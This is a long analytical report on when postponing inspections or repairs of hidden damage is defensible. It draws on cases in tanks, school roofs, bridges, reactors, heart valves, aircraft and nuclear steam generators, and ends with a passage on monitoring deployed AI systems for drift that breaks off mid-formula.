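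*Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (Rush and Neumann, 2026) reports that the company's president, Matt Peerboom, told staff that the federal account left out "important facts and context". State investigators concluded that the liquid's pressure had exceeded the strength of the thinned walls, but the company maintains that nobody has yet established the root cause and plans to appeal against its penalties, according to KLOG's *Nippon Appealing State Penalties for May 26th Disaster*. The company's own analysis is unlikely before late spring or early summer 2027, according to KLOG's *Nippon Dynawave Disaster Investigation Update*. A different cause might reduce the company's share of the blame for the collapse, but it would not justify the decision to keep using the tank, because API 653 required action based on the measured thickness alone.

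The state issued 75 citations and a $9.18 million workplace safety penalty, more than three times its previous record. Forty-three of the citations were for running the tank unchanged, one for each week after the first report. Counting by week is sensible because the company could have stopped in any of those weeks.

### Aerated concrete in English schools

Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete, or RAAC, is a lightweight, bubbly concrete that British builders used for roof panels in the decades after the Second World War. A UK Parliament committee warned in a report that it can fail and bring a building down suddenly. Engineers can usually tell whether a roof contains RAAC, but they have more trouble judging a panel's condition because they can't easily see whether the steel inside has corroded or reaches far enough over the supporting wall.

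The Department for Education knew of the danger well before it closed any classrooms in 2023. It had rated the risk of a fatal building collapse as "critical and very likely" since 2021, according to Schools Week's *700k pupils in schools needing major repair work*, which cites *Condition of school buildings* (June 2023) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In 2022 the department sent a questionnaire to 14,900 schools of the relevant age. By May 2023, 8,600 of them had not replied, had not finished the work or did not know about the risk, according to Tes' *RAAC*.

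The results already available indicated the size of the problem. By May, specialists had investigated 196 of a planned 600 schools and confirmed RAAC in 65, The Construction Index reported. At that rate, about 200 of the 600 would have had RAAC. The eventual total for schools and colleges was 237.

Until that August, schools had to vacate rooms only where an engineer rated the RAAC as critical, and could keep using other rooms while monitoring them. Over the summer, panels with lower-risk ratings failed. On 31 August, days before the new term, the Department for Education told schools to vacate every space with confirmed RAAC, whatever its rating, until they had made it safe. The department's *Updated list of education settings with RAAC* attributes the change to new cases that reduced officials' confidence in buildings with the material.

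It gave that instruction to 104 schools and colleges, and 52 more had already taken precautions that year. Most closed only part of their buildings. Susan Acland-Hood, the department's most senior official, later told a House of Commons committee that nine of these 156 turned out not to have RAAC. Of the remaining 147, coincidentally also 104 were teaching all their pupils in person at the start of term. Another 20 mixed in-person and remote teaching, 19 had delayed the start of term, and four were fully remote, so at most 23 had shut completely.

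The disruption was short for most pupils. About two weeks after the first list came out, all 147 schools were offering some in-person teaching. The Department for Education's *New guidance on RAAC in education settings* (2024) describes how schools used other buildings, propped up ceilings and installed temporary classrooms. Permanent repair has been much slower. By a later UK government count, workers had removed RAAC from 62 of the 237 schools and colleges.

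The old rule relied on a rating that had a lower probability of detection than officials had assumed. Dropping the rating was a blunt response, since an imperfect rating can still help to decide which roofs to prop first. But with children due back within days, the department had no time to find out how imperfect the rating was. If the surveys had moved faster, schools could have done much of this work during the summer holiday, when closing classrooms disrupts very little teaching.

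### Other bridges with Dresden's kind of steel

After the Carola Bridge collapsed, clean inspection reports for similar bridges were much less reassuring. Saxony's road authority closed the Elbe bridge at Bad Schandau, upstream of Dresden, in November 2024. The closure was hard on residents and businesses because the nearest alternative road bridge was about 20 km away in Pirna. After a load test, the authority reopened the bridge in April 2025 to vehicles of up to 7.5 tonnes and kept it under acoustic monitoring.

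In March 2025, a crack grew in Berlin's Ringbahn bridge, built in 1963 on the A100 motorway. The operator restricted traffic, then closed the bridge, and crews demolished it within weeks.

Acoustic monitoring detects the burst of sound that a tensioned wire releases when it snaps. Sensors fixed to the concrete pick up the sound, and differences in arrival time show roughly where the wire broke. Traffic can continue during monitoring, which makes the method attractive for hidden cables.

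But the sensors detect only breaks that occur after they are installed. Suppose a bridge has 100 cables and can safely lose 40. If 10 have already failed, 30 more can safely fail, but if 35 have failed, only five more can. The sensors can't distinguish between these cases. The owner therefore needs other evidence of the bridge's starting condition, such as a load test or steel samples, and should decide in advance how many new breaks would require closing the bridge.

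### Short runs for cracked reactor cores

Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors have cores built from thousands of graphite bricks, with vertical channels for the fuel and the control rods that shut the reactor down. Radiation changes the graphite over decades, and the bricks eventually crack. Cracked bricks could shift during an earthquake and distort a channel enough to obstruct a control rod. Workers cannot replace the bricks. They inspect the channels with cameras, but only a sample of them and only while the reactor is off.

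At Hunterston B in Scotland, the operator EDF had a limit of 350 cracked bricks among the roughly 3,000 in each reactor. In March 2018 an inspection of Reactor 3 led to an estimate of about 370. The reactor stayed shut for more than two years while EDF prepared a new safety case with a limit of 700.

Doubling a limit just after exceeding it looks bad, and it partly resembles NASA's treatment of the eroded shuttle seals. But the original 350 was a cautious operating limit, well below the number at which EDF's analysis predicted trouble with the control rods. EDF also tested models of distorted cores, and the reactor had some specially jointed rods to cope with bent channels. Whether 700 was acceptable depended on how well those models represented a core that nobody could examine in full.

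The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, let EDF run each reactor only for a limited period before stopping it for another inspection. In August 2019 it let Reactor 4 run for about four months, and a year later it let Reactor 3 run for about six. It set the limits by the energy the reactor produced, which is a better measure of damage to the graphite than calendar time. After final runs of similar length, Reactor 3 closed in November 2021 and Reactor 4 in January 2022.

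Four stations with graphite cores were still operating in September 2025, when EDF postponed the planned closure of Heysham 1 and Hartlepool to March 2028. The other two, Heysham 2 and Torness, were due to close in March 2030. These dates depend on further graphite inspections, so they are closer to forecasts than to permission to keep operating until then.

### Heart valves that were dangerous to replace

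The Björk–Shiley convexo-concave valve was an artificial heart valve with a tilting disc, held in place by small metal struts. Surgeons implanted about 86,000 of them between 1979 and 1986. In a small share, one strut broke and the disc escaped. About two-thirds of these failures were fatal. A patient could have a working valve replaced, but this required another open-heart operation, which might also be fatal.

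A simplified calculation shows how doctors could compare the two risks. Let L be the number of years the patient could otherwise expect to live, m the chance of dying in the operation, r the yearly chance of a fracture, and f the chance that a fracture is fatal. If the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is

- (1 − m) × L with a replacement
- L / (1 + r × f × L) with the original valve.

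The table assumes that 5% of patients die in the operation and that two-thirds of fractures are fatal. It leaves out complications and any risk from the new valve.

| Expected years without the fracture risk | Yearly chance of fracture | Life expectancy if replaced | Life expectancy if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 19.0 years | 19.7 years |
| 20 | 1% | 19.0 years | 17.6 years |
| 5 | 1% | 4.75 years | 4.84 years |

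Replacement becomes worthwhile at a yearly fracture risk of about 0.4% for the patient expected to live another 20 years, and about 1.6% for the one expected to live another five. The second threshold would be higher if it included the higher surgical risk that older patients usually face.

Birkmeyer, Marrin and O'Connor published a fuller analysis in *The Lancet* in 1992. They compared life expectancy with and without replacement surgery for valves of different sizes, opening angles and positions in the heart. The valves' fracture risks ranged from almost nothing to more than 1% a year. Replacement did not benefit patients with the lowest-risk valves. Under a general recall, some patients would therefore have died from surgery to remove valves that would probably have outlasted them.

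The strut had two legs, and one could break while the other still held the disc. In the 1990s doctors learned to detect some of these half-broken struts with high-quality X-ray images, which gave them a way to narrow down whom to operate on. But a false alarm could lead to a fatal operation. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a half-broken strut, and that the X-ray finds eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients. Surgeons would then operate on about 58 people, and about three would die. If all eight struts would otherwise have broken completely, the operations would prevent about five deaths. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, surgery would kill about as many people as it saved.

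### Cracks on an older aircraft

On 6 August 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published an order to inspect an estimated 471 Boeing 737 MAX jets for cracks. Cracks had appeared on the previous generation of 737s, in a metal sheet that reinforces the body around openings such as doors. ABC News' *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets* (2026) reports that nobody had found such cracks on the MAX, but the FAA argued that its similar design and manufacture made it susceptible too.

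The lack of cracks on the MAX is weak evidence against that argument. Fatigue cracks take time to grow, and the MAX is the younger aircraft. Even if inspectors had checked all 471 jets perfectly and found nothing, that would only have shown that few or none had a detectable crack yet.

The FAA relied on evidence from a related design, much like the evidence from sister reactors that the NRC had considered too indirect to justify an order at Davis-Besse. But the FAA also asked for much less, since airlines did not have to ground the fleet and mechanics could reach the part without dismantling the whole aircraft. Regulators should need less evidence to require a check that is less burdensome.

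The FAA did not hurry either. Boeing had sent airlines inspection instructions for the older model in 2019, and the FAA made those inspections mandatory in 2021. It proposed the MAX order in November 2025, and the final order took effect on 10 September 2026. Boeing had already extended the inspections to the MAX before the order, so the gap between the two models was shorter in practice than in the FAA's orders. That pace is reasonable for a slow crack in a known location, but it would be far too slow for a tank whose walls are already thinner than the safe minimum.

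### How much a restriction depends on the hidden fault

Restriction is attractive because it lowers the risk without the expense of a full stop. How well it works depends on what the owner has to know about the hidden damage. A prop under a school ceiling can hold up a good panel or a bad one, so the builder doesn't need to know which panels are bad. Lowering the liquid level in a tank is safe only if the thickness measurements are right. Setting a weight limit on a bridge requires some idea of how many cables are left.

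A restriction can also reduce the load without slowing the damage. Steel cables in a prestressed bridge are under tension even when the road is empty, so keeping lorries off does not stop stress corrosion. The restriction reduces the load on the remaining cables, but the owner still has to watch for new breaks. Hunterston's short runs, by contrast, did limit the damage, because the graphite ages with use.

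The cases also differ in what happens if nobody makes a decision. A Hunterston reactor that had reached the end of its permitted run had to stay off until the regulator agreed to a restart, so a delay in EDF's paperwork kept it shut. The weakened tank at Longview stayed full and in use until somebody chose to stop it, and that choice belonged to Nippon Dynawave, the company that would bear the cost.

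That difference probably explains unheeded findings better than inspection quality does. The Longview contractor had already labelled the repair its top priority, so stronger wording might not have helped. The airline instructions that Nowlan and Heap describe attach a consequence to each finding. A similar rule for tanks could require the owner to lower the level within days of a bad thickness report, and to empty the tank if the repair has not begun by a set date.

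### Closures that turn out to be needless

A second survey found that nine of the 156 English schools and colleges first listed as having RAAC, or about 6%, did not have it. Those were clear false alarms, but it is harder to say whether the other closures were needless. Most of the vacated panels would probably not have fallen that term, but nobody could identify which ones, so a closure could be justified on the evidence even if the roof would have held.

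Bad Schandau is similar. The bridge passed a load test after five months, but the authority did not have that result when it closed the bridge, so the result does not show that the closure was wrong. The five-month wait is easier to criticize, because a faster test would have kept the same protection with less disruption to the town.

A second check after an alarm is useful if people have agreed how they will act on the result. The English surveys allowed nine schools to return to normal. At Longview, two further inspections confirmed the danger, but nothing changed as a result. It makes sense to restrict the use of a system that might kill people without warning while waiting for the second result, especially if the first measurement is below a calculated safety limit.

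A needless closure often harms people other than those who ordered it. Pupils lose lessons and commuters take detours, while an official who leaves a dangerous building open may face an inquiry. A private owner often has the opposite incentive, because it loses production during a stop and may bear only part of the harm from a disaster. We should therefore expect some public bodies to order closures too readily and some companies to wait too long, although six cases are far too few to show how common either mistake is.

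### Why uneventful delays are missing from the record

Case studies make postponing repairs look more dangerous than it usually is. After a tank failure kills 11 people, investigators interview witnesses and read old emails. If another company postpones a similar repair for ten months and then completes it, there may be no public record beyond an invoice. This is selection bias, because the outcome of a decision affects whether anyone studies it.

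Suppose that owners postpone 1,000 repairs and that 10 of the delays end in disaster. Investigators write reports on all 10 disasters but on only 10 of the 990 uneventful delays. A reader of the 20 reports would see disaster in half of them, although the real rate is 1%. More generally, if F is the true share of delays that end in disaster, a is the chance that a disaster gets a report, and b is the chance that an uneventful delay gets one, the apparent disaster rate is

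F × a / [F × a + (1 − F) × b].

Nobody knows b for industrial tanks, and it could easily be far below 1%. If it were 0.1% in this example, the apparent rate would be about 91%. Reading more disaster reports cannot correct the estimate, because they only cover cases that ended in disaster.

In the Longview investigation, state inspectors cited the company for missing internal inspections, or for not acting on external ones, at 14 tanks, only one of which had collapsed. The other 13 cases probably became public only because of that collapse. They show how much neglected maintenance can exist without an accident to reveal it. But 1 in 14 is not a failure rate, since the tanks had different defects and the state chose this mill because a tank had already failed.

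Investigators often find a warning before a disaster, but that doesn't show how often the same warning is followed by no disaster. A vague complaint about an old tank might be common and nearly useless for predicting failure. The Longview reports are much stronger evidence because they compared the measured wall thickness with a calculated minimum. We can criticise the decision to keep that tank in use without knowing how many other owners took similar risks and had no failure.

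Operators can make the opposite selection. A company that cites its own past delays is choosing from systems that survived them, and owners whose equipment failed can no longer make that argument. Both sets of records may omit quiet near misses, particularly if reporting one could lead to a fine or a shutdown.

The remedy is to record every decision before anyone knows how it will end. The valve studies came closer to this than the accident reports, because researchers could follow whole groups of patients and count both the valves that broke and the far larger number that did not. The British regulator's published permissions for Hunterston also record a series of cautious runs that ended without an accident. For tanks and bridges, a useful register would list each overdue repair or inspection, the reason for waiting, any restriction and the eventual condition of the part. Recording the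 condition is essential because a delay that ended without a failure may have been safe or may have come within weeks of a collapse.

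## How nuclear regulators justify longer intervals when inspections find little

American nuclear records avoid part of that selection bias. An operator that wants to inspect a safety-related part less often than the rules require has to ask the NRC, and the agency publishes its reasons for agreeing. Readers can therefore examine the case for waiting as it was made before anyone knew the outcome.

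Two of the clearest cases concern steam generators, the heat exchangers in a pressurized water reactor. Hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin metal tubes and boils the water around them into steam for the turbine. The tubes also keep the reactor's radioactive water out of the steam system. Plants inspect the tubes and the welds of the thick outer vessel on separate schedules, and the NRC has allowed longer intervals between inspections of both.

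### Longer intervals for steam generator tubes

Inspectors check the tubes during refuelling shutdowns by drawing a probe through them. The probe sets up small electric currents in the metal, and flaws disturb those currents. If a tube looks too weak, workers plug it at both ends to stop water flowing through it.

In April 2021 the NRC issued TSTF-577, which changed the standard operating rules as an industry task force had proposed. The new limits on the time between inspections depend on the alloy (NRC, 2022). They are set in months of full-power operation, so a month at half power counts as half a month.

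| Tube alloy | Old maximum interval | New maximum interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy 690 | 72 months | 96 months |
| Alloy 600 | 48 months | 54 months |
| Alloy 600, if the plant has never found a crack and examines every tube with an enhanced probe | 48 months | 72 months |

Inspectors can reach the tubes only when the plant refuels, usually every 18 or 24 months, so the effect of the extra six months depends on the refueling cycle. A plant on an 18-month cycle can run three cycles between inspections under the 54-month limit, up from two under the 48-month limit. A plant on a 24-month cycle gains nothing, because only two cycles fit within either limit. For Alloy 690, the change adds one cycle on both schedules.

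NRC's 2007 report *U.S. Operating Experience With Thermally Treated Alloy 690 Steam Generator Tubes* covers the early record of these tubes. By the end of 2004, US plants had put 577,070 of them into service and plugged 333, or 0.06%. They had plugged 65% of those before the generators started work and only about 117 afterward. About 80 tubes had worn against a support or a loose part, but nobody had found corrosion or cracking.

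The number of tubes makes this record look stronger than it is. The 30 reactors had run on the new tubes for less than six years each on average, or about 173 years in total. If cracks in this alloy take 20 years to appear, half a million young tubes would show none. By 2021 the oldest tubes had been in use for about 30 years, so results from after 2004 are stronger evidence than the earlier count.

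Tubes that resist corrosion can still fail from wear. In January 2012, an Alloy 690 tube leaked at the San Onofre plant in California, less than a year after the reactor had started up with new steam generators. Tubes had vibrated and worn against one another, and the owner closed the plant permanently in 2013. A shorter maximum interval would not have helped, because the leak came before the first scheduled inspection. But the leak shows that regulators can't rely on an alloy's good record in place of a record for the particular design.

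### The forecast each plant must make

The actual interval may have to be shorter than the maximum. After an inspection, the operator must also make an operational assessment, a forecast of whether the tubes will stay strong enough until the next one. Under the standard US rules, a tube must be able to withstand three times the pressure difference it faces in normal full-power operation.

The engineers start with the deepest flaw that could still be in service, including one that the probe missed or measured as too shallow. They add the growth they expect before the next inspection and compare the total with the deepest flaw that a sufficiently strong tube can have. If d is the starting depth, g the growth per year and D the greatest acceptable depth, the longest safe interval is

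T = (D − d)/g.

Suppose the probe could miss a crack 30% of the way through a tube's wall, cracks grow by up to 6% of the wall a year, and a tube is strong enough until a crack reaches 66%. T is then six years, so the operator could not use the full 96-month limit. If the probe could miss a crack of 42%, T would fall to four years. The operator may therefore have to inspect early even when the last inspection found nothing.

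At one point the industry wanted to rely on this forecast alone. Its first draft of TSTF-577, in September 2019, set a fixed maximum interval between inspections, but a second draft eight days later had no such limit (Klein, 2020, *Audit Plan for the Regulatory Audit of Electric Power Research Institute*).

Klein, an NRC engineer, planned an audit of the evidence for Alloy 600, which had cracked at some plants. He asked for a list of the known cracks with their dimensions, and for the industry's reasons for leaving any out of its growth estimates. He also wanted to know how the industry had adjusted its detection curves, whether crack growth at one plant was a fair guide to growth at another, and how the forecasts accounted for cracks from the two most recent refuelling seasons.

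The final rule has fixed limits. That seems wise, because any error in the growth and detection rates used in a forecast carries over into the result. A fixed limit at least restricts how long such an error can go unnoticed.

The longer intervals also shrink if a plant finds a crack. The NRC slides give the example of a plant with four Alloy 600 generators that examines every tube, finds no cracks and qualifies for the 72-month limit. Two refuellings later, it examines generators 1 and 3 and finds a crack in generator 1. All four generators immediately drop to the 54-month limit. The plant must look for the same type of cracking in generators 2 and 4 at the next refuelling, and in 1 and 3 at the one after that.

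### A 30-year interval at Millstone 2

In July 2020 Dominion, which runs the Millstone plant in Connecticut, asked the NRC to let it inspect certain steam generator welds at Unit 2 every 30 years instead of every 10. Some of these welds join the thick steel sections of the outer vessel, and others attach the nozzles where pipes connect. The NRC agreed a year later and explained its reasons in *Millstone Power Station Unit 2*.

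Dominion relied mainly on two studies by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body. One, *Technical Bases for Inspection Requirements for PWR Steam Generator* (2019), considers 16 ways the welds might deteriorate and concludes that only fatigue could matter much. NRC staff agreed, partly because this type of steel strongly resists stress corrosion cracking in those conditions. The simulation that follows includes only fatigue cracks, so the rest of the case depends on that conclusion. The NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse went wrong at this same step of deciding which kinds of deterioration mattered.

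The simulation uses a program called PROMISE, which follows one imaginary crack at a time.

1. The program puts a crack on the inner surface of the weld. It draws the depth from measurements of manufacturing flaws in a reactor vessel that never entered service. About 90% of these cracks are no more than 2 mm deep.
2. It draws a growth rate and a value for the steel's toughness, each from a range based on earlier data.
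3. The crack grows as the plant heats up, cools down and changes pressure.
4. When an inspection is due, the program finds or misses the crack at random, with a better chance of finding a deeper one. It treats a crack that it finds as repaired and lets a missed one keep growing.
5. The weld ruptures if the stress at the tip of the crack exceeds the steel's toughness. It counts as leaking if the crack gets 80% of the way through the wall.

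EPRI ran this simulation 10 million times for each case. If F of N simulated welds fail within t years, the yearly probability of failure is F/(N × t). One failure in 10 million runs of 80 years gives 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which is exactly the rupture probability that NRC staff used for the most vulnerable of the vessel welds.

The NRC took the limit of 10⁻⁶ failures a year from a rule on reactor vessels. For that rule, it had assumed that any crack through the vessel wall would damage the core, which ties the limit to the agency's core damage guidelines. Staff considered the limit cautious for steam generators because a steam generator rupture is less serious than a reactor vessel rupture.

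The result is 800 times below the limit. Chance is unlikely to have distorted it much, because even five or six failures in 10 million runs would leave it more than 100 times below the limit. Errors in the inputs are a bigger worry, so EPRI also ran the simulation with pessimistic values.

| Part and pessimistic assumptions | Yearly rupture probability before | After | Below the limit of 10⁻⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
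| Vessel weld: 90% more stress | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.33 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes, narrowly |
| Vessel weld: more stress, more variable toughness, and only half of the weld examined | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.46 × 10⁻⁶ | No |
| Feedwater nozzle: more stress, more variable toughness and 100 times as many flaws | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | No |

The assumption of half coverage was realistic because inspectors at Millstone could examine only about half of one weld. In the simulation, reducing coverage from full to half made a rupture about 350 times as likely. NRC staff therefore multiplied the original 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ by 350 and got 4.4 × 10⁻⁷, less than half the limit.

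The staff did not apply the factor of 350 to the case with 90% more stress, which would have given about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, more than 250 times the limit. That figure is probably too pessimistic, since the two effects may not simply multiply. The staff used the lower stress because the proportions of Millstone's vessel suggested that its stress was no higher than in EPRI's original model. The approval therefore depends heavily on the stress calculation being right for the welds that inspectors can see least of.

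Two other kinds of evidence supported the request. EPRI calculated how long the largest flaw that the engineering code accepts would take to become a leak, using average values for everything else. The shortest time was 147 years. After 80 years, the stress at the crack tip in one nozzle would slightly exceed the allowed limit, at 101 units against 100, but inspectors had examined all of that nozzle at Millstone and found only acceptable flaws.

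The inspection record was also good. Millstone had completed four rounds of 10-year inspections, and Dominion submitted the results of the third and fourth, which showed no flaws above the code's limits. For the first two rounds, Dominion told the NRC only how much of the surviving original welds inspectors would have covered. EPRI's industry survey covered 1,374 examinations of similar welds. Four reactors had reported flaws above the limits, but EPRI attributed none of those flaws to wear or cracking in service.

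### What the NRC authorised

The NRC authorised the 30-year interval only until Unit 2's licence expires on 31 July 2035, although Dominion wanted to include an inspection period that runs to March 2040. The authorisation covers only the listed welds at that reactor. The NRC did not approve EPRI's studies for general use, and every other inspection requirement in the code still applies.

Dominion's schedule has inspections 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70 years into the plant's life, but the plant's licence runs out at year 60. Unless something else prompts an inspection, the decision therefore lets Dominion run the plant to the end of its licence without examining these welds again. If Dominion obtained a longer licence, it would need a new authorisation or would have to return to the 10-year timetable.

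### Why NRC staff wanted inspections to continue

EPRI went further, arguing that a weld that passes an inspection before entering service needs no other inspection for up to 80 years. Dominion repeated this in its application, and NRC staff rejected it in the same decision that granted the longer interval. They noted that the pessimistic cases exceeded the limit even with several inspections during the plant's life, and the results would have been worse with none.

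The half-coverage result supports the staff. Leaving a weld unexamined can't be safer than examining half of it, so under the same assumptions the simulated inspections must make a rupture at least 350 times less likely than it would be with no inspections. Such inspections are hard to call unnecessary unless one is very sure of the original inputs.

The two sides explained their positions more fully to a panel of the NRC's outside advisers in November 2024, as transcribed in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Fuels, Materials & Structures Subcommittee* (2024). NRC reviewer David Dijamco wanted plants to keep inspecting a sample of the welds, which the agency calls performance monitoring. He said this would provide direct evidence of any damage, test whether the analysis still held, and reveal unexpected kinds of damage, which no simulation of fatigue can reveal.

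His colleague Dan Widrevitz explained the point as a search for evidence against a theory. If, according to the analysis, fatigue would need 400 years to drive a crack through a weld, inspectors should find nothing, so a single serious crack would count against the whole analysis. On this view, a sample is worth inspecting even though inspectors will almost always find nothing.

Robert Grizzi of EPRI replied that by 2019, US plants had carried out 2,201 examinations of steam generator welds and nozzles and reported three flaws, none of which had developed in service. He knew of none since. The count of flaws doesn't quite match EPRI's earlier survey of fewer welds, but neither includes any damage from service. Engineers chose the 10-year interval some 40 or 50 years ago, largely by judgement, when the plants had no record to go on. Grizzi also argued that inspections expose workers to radiation,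 cost money and draw attention away from parts that need it more.

The NRC's own risk models provide some support for the last argument. When staff ranked plant systems by how much risk rises if they fail, emergency feedwater came second on average, although the engineering code places it in a lower class than the reactor's main cooling system. The ranking varied enormously from plant to plant, so it can't determine where a particular operator should look, but it does suggest that the traditional timetable doesn't always direct inspectors to the most important parts.

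Greg Halnon, a committee member, was less impressed by the lack of findings and asked whether an inspection had no value if it confirmed that a design was sound. Grizzi agreed that it had value and said the question was how often to repeat it.

Halnon also brought up the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, where a weld in a large reactor pipe had cracked. Grizzi answered that the weld did not belong in the count because it was a different type, joining two different metals. Halnon later added that the inspection probe had lifted off the surface exactly where the crack was, and that the examination had still met the code. Grizzi's answer is fair about the material, but it does not address this inspection problem, because a probe can lift off any type of weld.

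### How large the sample should be

NRC staff size the sample by asking how many inspections would probably reveal a problem if there were one. Dijamco's example was the pressurizer, a vessel that controls the pressure of the reactor's water. The United States has 61, one for each pressurized water reactor. Staff assume that 5% of them are cracked and want a 90% chance of finding at least one of those. For n inspections, the requirement is

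1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.90,

which gives n = 45. Over 30 years, the ordinary rules would require three inspections of each pressurizer, or 183 in total. Forty-five is about 25% of 183, and 25% is the share that the staff use.

So the chance of finding a cracked pressurizer reaches 90% only after three decades. After 15 inspections, a third of the sample, it is 54%. The formula also assumes that inspectors always notice the crack when they examine a cracked pressurizer. If they notice half of such cracks, 45 inspections have a 68% chance of finding one, and the plants would need 91 inspections to reach 90%.

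The staff count whole vessels because welds in different places have different shapes and stresses, so they are not one uniform population. But the staff give partial credit, so examining two of a pressurizer's ten welds counts as 0.2 of an inspection. For one group of nine reactors, the ordinary rules would have required 14 pressurizer inspections over the period. A quarter of that is 3.5, which the staff rounded up to four. The operator offered three full inspections and several partial ones that added up to one more.

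Giving credit for partial inspections is practical, but five plants could examine the same two convenient welds and count the combined result as one complete pressurizer inspection. David Rudland, a senior NRC adviser, said that staff wanted inspectors to look at every category of weld at some point. Dijamco recommended doing the sample inspections late in the longer interval, when any damage has had time to grow large enough to find.

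Grizzi counted 930 steam generator examinations still due before the current licences of US plants expire. The industry proposed doing 308 of them, spread across plants and years, which is more than the minimum of a quarter, or about 232. Each plant would have to examine some of the places where EPRI's analysis predicts the highest stress.

Those are the right places to look for fatigue, but perhaps not for damage that the analysis leaves out, and finding such damage is one of the staff's main reasons for having a sample. A better plan would probably include some welds chosen at random. Halnon worried that welds in awkward or highly radioactive places might never be examined, and Grizzi could not promise that each would be. He pointed out that the existing rules have the same gap, since a plant with four steam generators may examine only one or two of them.

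Another committee member, Walter Kirchner, asked what would happen if inspectors found a serious flaw in the sample. Widrevitz replied that when the NRC approves longer intervals for a group of plants, the plan includes an automatic increase in inspections at the other sites. Without that condition, one plant could repair its flaw while the other plants kept relying on the analysis that the flaw had contradicted.

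By then, the NRC had received about 15 requests like Millstone's, and its staff were drafting general guidance. The draft covers how much monitoring a plan includes, what kind, how often, and which results would lead to more. It calls for closer attention to new materials and designs, which have little track record. If an unfamiliar flaw appears at one site, the first response is to inspect more there, and if it appears at several, other plants should check for it too.

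Dennis Bley, a consultant to the committee, expected many people to want a formula for how many samples to take. Widrevitz thought situations varied too much for such a formula. The NRC had made a similar argument after Davis-Besse.

### The one-time deferrals of 2020

Some deferrals in 2020 were a response to the COVID-19 pandemic. In its first months, several operators asked to postpone steam generator inspections once, until a later refuelling, because the work brings many outside contractors into a plant. The NRC approved such requests. Anti-nuclear campaigners objected that operators were putting off safety checks when illness might also leave them short of staff.

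The pandemic made inspections more dangerous for the people doing them, which is a good reason to accept somewhat more risk from waiting. But it provided no new information about the condition of the tubes. An extra 18 months was therefore defensible where the operator's forecast, with realistic allowance for missed cracks, already covered that period. If it didn't, the plant needed to find a safer way to do the inspection or stay shut until it could.

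A one-cycle deferral is also easier to control than a permanent change, as long as it happens only once. At the next inspection, the operator can compare the predicted growth with the actual growth before asking for any further extension.

### Little damage or a poor search

A well-justified deferral applies to damage that is slow and of a known kind. The operator forecasts how far the damage could get before the next inspection and shows that the part would still be strong enough under pessimistic assumptions. The deferral has an end date, inspectors keep checking a sample, and a bad result shortens the interval without further debate. The tube rules come close to this standard. The Millstone decision includes the forecast and the end date, but it requires no further sampling of the listed welds at Unit 2, so any early warning would probably have to come from other plants.

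All of these arguments also rely on past inspections that found little, which could mean either that the parts are sound or that inspectors are missing damage.

In the Millstone simulation, inspectors had only about an 18% chance of finding a crack 2 mm deep. NRC staff recognised that the detection curve came from a stricter standard for reactor vessels, and that steam generator inspections might do worse. They accepted the curve because most of the simulated cracks were so small that inspectors would usually miss them under either standard, and because EPRI's tests had not shown detection to be one of the most important inputs. This reasoning is sound for small cracks but less reassuring for deeper ones, which are the most likely to cause a rupture and the most important to catch.

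If 0.1% of welds are cracked and inspectors find 90% of the cracks, they should find about two in 2,201 examinations. They should also find about two if 0.5% are cracked and they find only 18% of the cracks, so the inspection records would look the same with five times as many cracks. By the 3/n rule, 2,201 examinations that find no cracks limit the share of cracked welds to about 0.14% if detection is perfect and to about 0.8% if inspectors find 18% of cracks. Both limits should be higher, because many of the examinations were repeat visits to the same welds.

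More inspections with the same method would narrow both estimates without showing which is right. Blind trials on steam generator welds would help. US plants have replaced many steam generators since the late 1980s, so engineers could also cut sections from the welds of retired ones, look for cracks under a microscope, and compare what they find with the last inspection report.

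## How long faults go unseen in deployed AI systems

The nuclear dispute over longer intervals starts from a fixed timetable and decades of inspection records. Operators of AI systems have no agreed timetable, and their records are short. To learn how people check AI systems in use, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from companies, universities and government, and reviewed 87 papers. The result was the report NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), in which Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds:

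- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service is consistent across its servers
- human factors, or how people use the system and how good its output is for them
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and rules
- large-scale impacts on people.

Rao and colleagues found few validated methods for any of these. Participants had no settled view of what to measure, how far a measurement should fall before somebody acts, or how often to check. One asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. The study collected opinions and did not measure how long faults last, so evidence on that has to come from studies of particular systems.

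### Why drift is hard to see

Checking whether a prediction was right requires finding out what happened. In medicine, this can mean having a clinician read the patient's chart or a laboratory confirm a diagnosis, which *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes is slow and expensive. Sometimes nobody finds out. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a person who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never connect the advice with the result.

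Averages also hide large drops in accuracy for small groups. If a model is 90% accurate for every group and its accuracy then falls to 60% for a group that makes up 5% of cases, overall accuracy falls only to 88.5%.

A model's output can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. For example, a hospital model might flag 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without early treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those illnesses, the records will show that only 20 became ill, and the model will look half as good as it is. A model can also look better than it is. If doctors order more tests for flagged patients, they will find more disease in them than in similar patients without a flag. Rao and colleagues list research on such feedback loops among the field's gaps.

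### How many cases it takes to notice

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as two statistical tests, one for changes in the incoming data and one for a drop in performance. The first test doesn't require outcome data, but the second usually does.

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, a reviewer who checks 100 recent cases can expect to find about 15 errors instead of the usual 10. The reviewer can't be sure from 15 errors that the model has declined, because a model that was still 90% accurate would make 15 or more errors in 100 cases about 7% of the time.

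The standard formula for the number of cases, of the kind that NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives, is

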